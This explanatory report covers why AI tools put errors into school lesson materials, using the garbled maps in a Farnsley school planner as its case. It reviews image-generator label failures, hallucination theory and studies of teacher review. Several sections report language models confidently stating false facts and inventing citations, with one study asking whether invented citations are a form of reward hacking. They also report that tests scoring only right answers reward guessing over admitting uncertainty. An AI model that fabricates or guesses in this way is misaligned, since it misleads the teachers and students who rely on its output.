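OpenAI released a newer version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says people now create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If only one in a thousand had a garbled label, that would be 4 million faulty pictures every week. There is little independent evidence on this version so far. Meow Apps' *AI Image Model Comparison* (2026) tested the current generators on four requests, including a labelled engine diagram and a map of a Japanese town. It rated a version of Images 2.6 best for quality and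 Google's Nano Banana 2.1 best for posters and maps, but it made only one picture per request, far too few to estimate an error rate.

### Gizmodo's test and the Farnsley map

Gizmodo's August 2026 test of four chatbots bears most directly on the Farnsley case, but it is also one of the least rigorous tests. Only Gemini garbled its map of the United States, which included a "Sork coast".

This shows that a mainstream product could still produce errors like those in the agenda in the month students received it. The errors therefore don't imply that the tool responsible was obscure or outdated.

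The test does not show that Farnsley used Gemini. A chatbot that garbled half of its maps would still pass a single attempt half the time, so three successes with no reported repeats are weak evidence that those products are reliable, and one failure is not enough to tell how often Gemini fails. The school must also have made its pages before 6 August, possibly long before, and companies often change the generator behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

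Gemini's failure is surprising given Nano Banana 2's score of 97. Gizmodo may have got an older version of the generator or an unlucky result. The request's wording could also explain part of the gap if Gizmodo asked for state names without listing them.

Claude's success may not be evidence of what image generators can do, because Claude has traditionally made diagrams by writing code. If it did so here, its map belongs with the code-drawn diagrams in the CAGE study. Gizmodo did not say how any of the chatbots made their maps.

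Gizmodo's other suggestion, that the pictures came from a major generator of about a year earlier, fits the benchmark results quite well. In August 2025 OpenAI's current generator was GPT Image 1, which did much worse than its successors on dense text. The most distorted labels in the agenda, such as "Lookoong", look more like the output of the open generators, which got over 80% of labels wrong in the CAGE study. But reporters picked out the worst labels, so these are weak evidence for an open generator. The errors narrow down the possible tools only a little. They are consistent with an old commercial generator, a cheap open one inside a product for schools, or a bad result from Gemini.

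### Drawing the labels with a font

A word processor never turns "Kentucky" into "Venecky", because it stores the word as a sequence of letters and looks up the shape of each letter in a font. Diagrams drawn with code work the same way. A language model writes an instruction to print the word "Mitochondria" at a given position, and the computer prints exactly those letters. Kukreja and colleagues call such a label "correct by construction".

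The language model still has to put the right word in the instruction, but language models do this kind of ordinary writing well. A short program can also check the words in the code against a list of the 50 states before anyone draws the map. The 3% to 4% of labels that failed in the CAGE study were probably missing, overlapping or misread by the text-recognition software, although the researchers did not break the failures down.

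A school doesn't need to write code to get the same benefit. It can ask an image generator for a picture without words and type the labels on top. For a map of the states, it is simpler to use an existing one from a reliable publisher or government agency. The names of the states have not changed since Alaska and Hawaii joined the Union in 1959, and the periodic table has had no new elements since 2016, so an AI tool has nothing to update. Similarly, Wang and colleagues left data-based maps, chemical structures and plots out of their test because they considered conventional software better suited to producing them.

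### Errors that a font does not prevent

Text set in a font appears exactly as entered, wherever the program puts it. If the code places "Vermont" on New Hampshire, the label will be spelled correctly, but on the wrong state. Gizmodo mentioned a recent example, a US State Department map of Africa with misplaced names.

The label exact-match rate would not detect this, because it only measures whether each label appears somewhere in the picture. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues demonstrated the problem by swapping pieces of text between positions in correct pictures. The score for correct text fell by 0.2 points, while the score for whether the text belonged to the right object fell by 100. Generators also make such errors themselves. One drew an economic chart with the requested figures of 2.0% and 0.5% but attached them to inflation instead of economic growth.

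The content of a diagram can be wrong even when every label is in place. Wang and colleagues compared AI-made scientific diagrams with the human-drawn originals, on a scale where 0.5 means equally good. The simplest of the four systems scored 0.54 for appearance and 0.47 for the accuracy of the content. The best system scored slightly above 0.5 on both, so accurate diagrams are possible, but both systems did better on appearance than on accuracy. Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, found the opposite pattern in one commercial product for scientific illustration, which scored 0.98 for the depicted content and only 0.74 for its text. That study was a pilot with eight tasks, so it is much weaker evidence.

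Physics diagrams are especially difficult because the direction of an arrow can matter as much as the words. *Towards Physics-Faithful Generation of Scientific Diagrams* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on 1,283 diagrams. An AI judge answered a list of questions about each picture, such as whether a particular force was present and pointed the right way. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 passed 68% of these checks. Almost no picture from any system passed all of them, even from the generator the researchers had trained for the purpose.

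The near-total failure is partly due to the length of the lists, since some diagrams had over a hundred questions and a single mistake by the judge was enough to fail a diagram. The commercial generators in the comparison were also from 2025. Still, a third of the individual checks failed, and a proofreader would miss many of those failures. A diagram of a block on a slope can have "gravity" and "friction" spelled correctly beside arrows that point the wrong way, and a student who copies it will learn the wrong physics.

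## Why language models state false facts in lesson materials

Anyone who read the garbled labels at Farnsley could see they were wrong. Language models seldom misspell words, so their errors usually look more like "Kentucky became a state in 1796", which is plausible but false. A school that uses AI to write the text of a planner or worksheet mainly needs to guard against such errors.

### How predicting the next word produces false statements

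Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more likely. Given an opening such as "Kentucky joined the Union in", the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

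This works well for Kentucky, because many documents give the year as 1792. But suppose a teacher wants a local history worksheet that says when a small town opened its library. The training text may not contain that date. It does contain many other sentences about libraries, so the model has learned that a year belongs there and roughly which years are plausible. It spreads its probability over those years, and the software picks one. The finished sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Kentucky, with nothing to show that the year was a guess.

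In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Three popular chatbots also gave incorrect titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

Other false statements come from mistakes repeated in the text models learn from. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (Lian, 2025) reports that language models asked how a wing produces lift still gave the common but wrong explanation that air moves faster over the top because it has to reach the back edge at the same time as the air below. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, since models also reproduce familiar human misconceptions. These errors may be harder to catch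 in school science, because the teacher may have learned the same misconception.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and two co-authors worked at OpenAI, and the third, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They set out to show that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training document were accurate. Their argument links writing a valid statement to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

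Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them random errors. Any language model can sort the pile. If the model gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, it goes with the valid statements, and otherwise it goes with the errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

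The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text and a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, 364 of those dates are wrong, so the threshold is 1 in 364. The model gives each date a probability of 1 in 365, just below the threshold, so it sorts them all as errors. It is right about the random errors and wrong about the valid statements, so its sorting error is one half. With two valid answers (the real date and "I don't know") and δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's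 actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%, close to that minimum.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error. The formula allows this because such a model would give all its probability to an answer that seldom occurs in the training text, which makes δ large. The theorem therefore shows only that a model cannot closely imitate its training text and also avoid errors about facts it has no way of learning. Developers have to use later training to correct these errors.

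Models spell well but get dates wrong because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, while one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Counting letters also follows a rule, but language models, like image generators, receive text as tokens rather than separate letters. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

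### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derived an approximate minimum error rate for arbitrary facts like birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is an estimate of how often a fact will come up that isn't in the text at all. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, then about 20% of future sightings will probably be of new species. In the same way, many one-off birthdays in the training text suggest that many other birthdays are missing from it.

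The theorem subtracts several correction terms, which matter unless the training set is very large. With a million training examples, the main correction is about 12 percentage points, so a one-off share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% in a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to about 19%.

According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns ran simulations that varied how much of a training set was novel, and found that hallucination changed as the theory predicts.

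Most of what schools teach is safe by this standard. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version of the work published in *Nature*) points out that language models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. The same is true of the names of the states, the chemical elements and the phases of the moon. If Farnsley had asked a language model to describe these in plain text, the answers would probably have contained few errors. Requests for details such as the founder of a local business, the opening date of a school or the source of a quotation are riskier.

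References to books and articles fit this pattern poorly. Authors and publishers mention a publication in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Repetition in the training data therefore makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

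### Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, be useful and avoid false statements. This stage, called post-training, reduces many kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after it because of how the industry grades them.

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses, it gains 0.3 points on average, and if it abstains, it gains nothing. Guessing is the better strategy no matter how small the chance. Now suppose the test deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. Guessing then loses 1.8 points on average (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8), so the model should abstain.

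In general, if an error costs *L* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

| Cost of an error | Chance of being right needed to justify a guess | Average result of guessing at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | +0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.

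Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a reasonably helpful answer containing false statements.

Two OpenAI models show how such scoring can mislead a buyer. SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when a particular Mexican politician was vice president. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. GPT-5-mini would be the better choice for someone making a worksheet,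 because a missing answer is easier to notice than a false one.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the main tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in each question. Teachers can do something similar by telling a chatbot to leave a blank wherever it is unsure. This should help, but not reliably. When the researchers stated the penalties, four leading models declined more questions as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored better by never answering.

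### Objections to the theory

In a talk about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Its theorems concern pretrained models, while teachers use chatbots that have been through post-training. Its claim about tests identifies the best strategy for a test-taker but does not show that test scores made any particular model guess.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, investigated the cause by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from before and after post-training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made post-trained models invent more of them and the original pretrained models invent fewer, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. This fits the idea that training rewards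 answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi's conclusion was "possibly, but not proven", because models that had simply learned to follow instructions might behave in the same way. A prediction that post-training would raise invention most where the incentive to invent citations was strongest also failed. The models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the rates don't apply to those, but the result is a good reason to check every item on an AI-written reading list.

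*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards affect guessing. It gave models partial credit for answering "I don't know" during training. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that changing the reward can reduce guessing, but it doesn't show that existing tests caused the guessing.

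*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring cannot work because a language model represents statistical patterns in text and cannot detect that it lacks a fact. If so, the model would produce "I don't know" as it does any other phrase, when the context resembles text where it has seen that phrase.

The GPT-5-mini results count against the strong form of this objection. When the model was free to decline, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When the researchers told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered nearly everything, and only 22% were right. So it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which suggests it had some information about its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.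 The objection is right to the extent that this information is poor, and more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini chose to give were wrong.

Researchers also disagree about whether false statements are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will make them on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that they are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. Both can be correct. A system that answered only from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless for writing a lesson. A tool that can write about anything will sometimes be wrong, so the practical question for a school is how often.

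The theory's treatment of truth is also limited. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything in the body of text from which the training documents come. The 2025 paper assumes that the training text is error-free and says that real error rates may be higher. Neither version predicts how often a model will repeat a popular mistake such as the false explanation of lift.

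### How accurate the leading models were in 2026

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models. They also tried a check in which each model answered twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they agreed, the software kept the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from two scores that *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports for each model.

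| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right after the check | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions and gave fewer false answers than either GPT-5 or Grok 4, though its accuracy was well below theirs.

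The researchers used default settings and warned that this was not a controlled comparison. The table covers the leading models of early 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so it probably overstates the error rates of the best ones available at the end of the year. SimpleQA also asks about much more obscure facts than most lessons contain, so a model that gets 44% of its questions wrong might make hardly any errors in a worksheet on photosynthesis.

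### Checking one model's work with another

The agreement check removed between a third and two thirds of the false answers. It works because guesses tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays did, while well-learned facts come out the same each time. But a model that has learned the false explanation of lift will probably give it twice, and the explanation will then pass the check. The check also discards some correct answers, which lowers accuracy and gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to use it.

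A different model might catch errors that the first one repeats, but it may repeat them too if it was trained on similar text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that AI judges favour longer answers even when those answers contain errors, and often accept false statements that are fluently written. A hurried teacher is likely to miss these errors too.

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for comments that AI tutors write on students' work. It rates each comment on 16 points, including clarity, usefulness and several kinds of hallucination, before a student receives it. When the researchers only prompted a language model to do the reviewing, its ratings of content quality showed limited agreement with those of human experts. The best version, which they trained on expert scores, matched the experts on 79.8% of judgments.

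That figure covers more than factual errors. Qian and colleagues found that models designed for step-by-step reasoning were particularly good at detecting hallucinations, but the comments concerned computer science assignments, so the result is little evidence of how well such a reviewer would check a history worksheet. A teacher who pastes a worksheet into a second chatbot and asks whether it is correct is using something closer to the untrained version. This can help the teacher find statements that need checking, but the chatbot's approval is weak evidence that the rest are true.

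### Web search and supplied source texts

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The software finds relevant pages and adds passages from them to the request, so the model can take facts from those passages instead of relying on what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation works the same way but usually draws on a chosen collection, such as a textbook and a teacher's notes.

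Both methods directly address rare facts. A model can get a date right even if it appears on only one web page, as long as the search finds that page. Both methods also help with recent events, because a model's knowledge goes out of date after its training text ends.

Search can fail at several stages. It may find nothing useful, and the model may then guess as before. It may find a page that is wrong, or one about another town with the same name. The model may also misstate an accurate passage. Search does little to prevent calculation mistakes, which could put wrong answers in the answer key for a mathematics worksheet.

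Legal research tools can fail this way often, even with a good collection of documents. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial tools that search a database of court cases before answering. Those tools were older than the ones available in late 2026, and legal questions are harder than most school material, but access to the right documents didn't guarantee a correct answer.

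Lian, whose company is based in Louisville, built MARK, a retrieval system for courses. It finds passages by matching the words in a student's question and by comparing meanings, then gives the most relevant ones to a language model. Students can rate the answers, and instructors can correct them. The system adds those corrections to its collection. Lian used it in a class as a substitute for office hours.

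According to Lian, systems of this kind still depend on the quality of their documents, can still hallucinate when a question is vague or open-ended, and often take instructors a lot of work to set up. If a school has published errors, a system that uses its documents can repeat them. For example, if the Farnsley agenda were in the collection, the answer to a student's question about the planets might include one called "Marc".

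Supplying a text may help teachers mainly by making fact-checking quicker. A teacher who asks for ten quiz questions based on a textbook chapter can check each answer against that chapter. Without the chapter, the teacher would have to find a reliable source for every answer.

### Measurements on lesson plans

Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, tested five models on one high-school physics topic, the electromagnetic spectrum. Each model wrote three plans for a 60-minute lesson, from requests that contained the same information under different headings.

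A program then looked in each plan for the expected equations and constants, such as the speed of light, and compared them with reference values. Values off by more than 10% counted as minor errors, and conceptual mistakes as major ones. The Hallucination Index counted each major error twice and each minor error once. Grok 4 averaged 2.00, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.33, GPT-5 2.50, Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.67 and DeepSeek V3.2 2.83.

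These scores came from omissions, so they don't mean that each plan contained two or three false statements. Liu found no factual inaccuracies in any of the plans, but the program also counted each missing expected item as a minor error. A plan could lose a point for leaving out Planck's constant, which a ninth-grade class may not need. The index is therefore closer to a measure of completeness, and it can't be used to tell which model states more falsehoods.

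The style of request also seemed to affect completeness. A format called RACE, which assigns the model a role and an action, did best, with an average of 2.20 compared with 2.90 for another format, COSTAR. The 2.20 comes from the results table. The text gives 2.0, but the table is probably right because only 2.20 agrees with the averages for the five models.

The study has other inconsistencies. The formula can only produce whole numbers, but an average of 2.50 over three plans implies a total of 7.5. Liu also dates the plans to June 2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August.

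The absence of factual errors is the more useful result, and the theory would predict it for a topic that appears in many textbooks. The evidence is still limited, because even if the 15 plans were a random sample, finding no errors in them would be compatible with errors in up to about 18% of such plans. The program's checks were also crude. It would have accepted a speed of light 7% too high, and because it looked for equations and constants, it could easily have missed a false sentence about, say, the dangers of microwaves.

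Liu cites a 2024 study by Powell and Courchesne, who reported factual errors and invented resources in first-grade science plans from ChatGPT. Liu also cites a 2024 experiment by Karaman and Göksu, in which 24 third-grade students learned mathematics from ChatGPT's lesson plans and 15 learned from teachers' plans. The two groups' final test scores did not differ significantly. With so few students, the result doesn't show that the plans were equally good, and a 25-question test could easily miss the effect of one or two false statements.

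In the largest of these studies, *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues collected 310 plans for eighth-grade civics in Massachusetts, containing 2,230 activities. They generated the plans with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, basing their requests on what ten local history teachers said they would type. The known versions of these tools date from 2024. The researchers rated the kind of thinking each activity required and how far the plans included the experiences of different groups, but they did not measure accuracy. The plans rarely called for higher-order thinking or introduced diverse perspectives.

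Trust and colleagues did not count false statements, so their results can't provide an error rate for AI-written lessons. Measuring one would require checking each factual claim in a sample of lesson plans and reporting the share that were false. A rate per claim would be more informative than a rate per plan, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims, whether in a long worksheet or on a map with 50 labels.

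## Whether teachers and students notice the errors

Even the best AI tools make errors, so a school that uses them relies on somebody to notice them. At Farnsley, a boy asked about "Venecky" on the drive home. Few errors are that easy to spot, and research on how well people find the harder ones is patchy.

### What each kind of check can catch

The quickest check is a glance, which shows only that a page has, for example, a map of the United States with a label on each state. Proofreading takes longer because it means reading every word, and fact-checking takes the longest because the reader has to look things up.

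| Error | Glance | Proofreading | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Venecky" on a map in a Kentucky school | Usually catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| "North Dahota" | Often misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| "Vermont" printed on New Hampshire | Misses it | Catches it if the reader knows the map | Catches it |
| "Kentucky became a state in 1796" | Misses it | Catches it only if the reader knows the date | Catches it |
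| A state missing from a list | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it only if the checker compares the whole list with a source |

Whether readers notice the errors in the middle column depends a lot on what they already know. A history teacher might question the date 1796, while a mathematics teacher would probably read on. A school can't count on its proofreader to catch these errors, because that person may not know much about every subject in the planner.

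AI-generated pictures can also show the wrong number of objects. In the study reported in *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026), 24 teachers tried several ways of making pictures for mathematics lessons with AI. When they steered the software partway through, only 70 of 117 pictures showed the right number of objects. If a worksheet asks children to add seven apples and five apples but shows eight in the first group, a teacher has to count them to find the mistake. The teachers thought control after generation was best for keeping the numbers right, though it automated less of the work.

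*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and separated errors that students would easily notice from those they would not. In one question about owning dogs or cats, the language model brought in birds and fish, which might confuse a student but would be hard to miss. Other feedback explained a concept wrongly but convincingly. The researchers assumed that these errors did more lasting harm because they "silently" gave students wrong ideas, but the study did not measure the harm.

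Some of the faulty explanations were incomplete rather than false. Six pieces of feedback did not mention that the Spearman coefficient, a measure of how closely two things are related, is valid for ordinal data such as rankings. A reader could check every sentence of such an explanation against a textbook and still not notice the omission.

Fact-checking also takes longer than proofreading. Looking up 100 claims at two minutes each would take more than three hours, while proofreading the same pages might take an hour. A teacher who used AI to save time has a reason to stop after proofreading.

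### Automation bias

People may also check less carefully because a machine did the work. Psychologists were studying this tendency, called automation bias, decades before chatbots existed. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) revisits Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that automation increases the need for skilled human judgment while weakening it, because operators lose practice and end up passively watching a machine, a task people do badly.

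In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, described in the same review, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report (omission errors) and followed its wrong instructions nearly every time (commission errors). This kind of research used simulated flights, so the percentages don't show how often a teacher will accept a bad worksheet. The review also cites evidence that people are 26% more likely to decide wrongly when they follow erroneous AI advice.

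Printing a wrong date in a planner because a chatbot supplied it would be a commission error. Relying on a spellchecker could lead to an omission error, because word processors generally ignore lettering inside a picture. A page with "Vitoiis" on its map might therefore show no red underlines.

Automation bias is a weak explanation for how someone could read the Farnsley map and miss the errors, because few people would accept "Lookoong" out of trust in software. It's more likely that nobody read the map, and trust in the tool could explain why nobody thought they needed to.

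If Bainbridge was right, better tools will make this problem worse. Someone who has checked 50 AI-written worksheets and found nothing wrong has little reason to read the next one closely.

### An experiment with planted errors

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured how often people with teaching experience caught an AI system's mistakes. The system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers recruited 12 raters from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and some teaching experience. The raters first watched 12 videos and scored them without help. They then saw the system's scores and the reasons for them, and recorded how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had secretly changed some of those scores by at least two points.

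The raters caught only 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the scores that were roughly correct, even though the conditions favoured them. They had already watched the videos and formed their own opinions, and their instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores. The analysis also excluded any planted error that took outside knowledge to spot.

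Larger errors were easier to catch. The raters caught 29% of the scores that were two points off, but only 55% of those that were four points off, the largest possible error on the 1-to-5 scale.

But the raters changed their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only 17% of those changes moved towards the AI's false score. Forming their own opinion first may have protected them. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a worksheet usually has no earlier version to compare it with.

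The 44% figure is only a rough guide to how well teachers would check facts. A score for pacing is partly a matter of taste, and the raters often disagreed with one another before they saw any AI scores. A wrong date is more clear-cut, so a teacher who looked it up would have firmer grounds for rejecting it. But a teacher has to decide to look it up, whereas the raters had to judge every score.

### How many teachers use AI and how many check it

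The Gallup survey found that 60% of American teachers used AI in their work, but it doesn't show how many of them read the AI's output closely or looked anything up. Asking teachers would only partly answer that question, because someone who skimmed a page may sincerely say they checked it.

Records of what people did with AI drafts are better evidence. Two large projects, one in British mathematics classes and the other in Indian government schools, recorded the edits people made. Edits are an imperfect measure of checking, because someone who reads a page carefully and finds nothing wrong makes no edits.

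### British tutors who reviewed every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, ran at five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. The trial tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini language model adapted for teaching. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi in their ordinary lessons.

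Eedi randomly assigned 91 students to receive written hints when they got a question wrong, and the other 74 to tutoring by online chat. It then randomly divided the tutoring sessions between human tutors working alone and LearnLM under a tutor's supervision. In the supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor had to approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers, with instructions to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves.

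Tutors approved 2,691 of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted (74.4%) without changes. The most common reason for changing the others was the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM's drafts included more questions after a student had understood and wanted to move on. Other edits made a message clearer, adjusted its tone or deleted an emoji.

An audit after the trial found no harmful content, but it found factual errors in five drafts (0.1% of the total). In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3. In another, it told a student who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". A third contained Chinese characters. The tutors had changed all five before sending them.

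The 0.1% figure is a minimum, because the auditors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. If a tutor approved a false statement without noticing, the audit would not have counted it. The true rate is probably still low. Even if the tutors had caught only 44% of the errors, like the raters in Taiwan, there would have been about 11 errors in total, or 0.3% of all drafts.

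The students also learned at least as much with LearnLM. After a supervised LearnLM session, they got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint. The difference between the two kinds of tutoring could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points in favour of human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM.

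### Indian lesson plans that people handled twice

In *Shiksha Copilot*, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger system of the same name in the Indian state of Karnataka. It writes lesson plans for grades 5 to 10 in English and in Kannada, the state's main language. It ran in government schools from December 2024 to March 2025 with 1,043 teachers and 23 curators. The curators were experienced or student teachers with a degree in the subject they reviewed.

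The system first retrieved passages from the official textbooks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used them to draft learning objectives. After curators corrected the objectives, GPT-4o wrote a plan in separate blocks, such as an activity or a set of questions. Curators checked whether each block was accurate and would work in a classroom. Another model translated the finished plan into Kannada, and Kannada-speaking curators reviewed the translation. Teachers then made their own copies, which they could edit.

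The curators changed only 314 of 7,744 English blocks (4.1%), and about 70% of those changes were to formatting. They changed the content of roughly 90 blocks (1.2%). Multiple-choice questions often needed correcting because the answer options were wrong or repeated. Such mistakes can teach a whole class the wrong answer. The curators took extra care with questions because students would use them directly.

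The Kannada plans needed far more work. In the 26 plans that Dennison and colleagues analysed, curators edited 94.4% of the blocks, nearly always to fix the language. For example, the translation used the word for "glasses" instead of "mirrors" and confused uniformity with symmetry. Some of these errors would have changed what students learned. The English originals had already passed review, so a school that translates a checked document with AI needs someone who reads the new language to check it again.

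One curator edited none of the English blocks, while another edited 16.67%. Differences between curators were nearly four times as large as those between subjects, which suggests that the amount of editing depended heavily on who was reading. Some edits were matters of taste, so the curators who changed the most did not necessarily catch the most errors. But this variation makes it hard to treat human review as a fixed standard.

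The teachers changed even less than the curators, modifying only 85 of the 5,542 plans they created (1.53%). Dennison and colleagues argue that the teachers did not trust the plans blindly. In interviews, experienced teachers said they adapted the plans in their heads and drew on other materials when they taught, but had no time to type the changes.

That is a fair reading of the interviews, but adapting a lesson is different from checking its facts. About 61% of the users made all their plans in a single day, and many needed them mainly because officials demanded written plans. People handled the plans at two stages, but only the curators were responsible for checking each block for accuracy.

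### Why a school planner is different

Both projects had good results, but their success depended on conditions that a school planner usually lacks, so they don't show that AI material is safe once a person has looked at it.

Each system received correct information before it wrote. LearnLM's instructions included the question, the right answer and an explanation of the student's mistake, and Shiksha Copilot had the official textbooks. But a staff member who asks a chatbot for a page on the moon's phases may supply no source, which makes errors more likely and leaves whoever checks the page with nothing to compare it against.

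The projects also required review. A tutor had to approve each LearnLM message before a student saw it, and only had to read a line or two at a time. The Farnsley section ran to 18 pages, and it is unclear whether anyone had to approve it. Tutors could also correct themselves in the next message if a student seemed confused, whereas a school that has handed out a printed planner has to get every copy back to correct it.

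Neither result is evidence about maps or charts, because neither project used pictures. LearnLM wrote short chat messages, and teachers in Karnataka complained that their plans contained no pictures. The most obvious errors in the Farnsley agenda were in the lettering inside pictures.

Subject matter is another difference. The LearnLM team warned that their trial offered limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, because it covered mathematics, where questions have precise answers. A planner might cover geography, chemistry and astronomy in a few pages, and few people know all three well enough to spot errors from memory.

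### What a second checker adds

Suppose a planner contains 100 statements, and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a figure assumed for illustration. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so if nobody reviews the planner, there is about an 87% chance that at least one error reaches students.

If each statement has a 2% chance of containing an error and a checker catches 70% of errors, each statement has a 0.6% chance of reaching students with an error (2% × 0.3). A second checker who works independently and also catches 70% would reduce that to 0.18%.

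| Review | Average number of errors left | Chance that at least one error reaches students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 87% |
| One checker who catches 44% | 1.1 | 68% |
| Two independent checkers who each catch 44% | 0.6 | 47% |
| One checker who catches 70% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Two independent checkers who each catch 70% | 0.18 | 16% |

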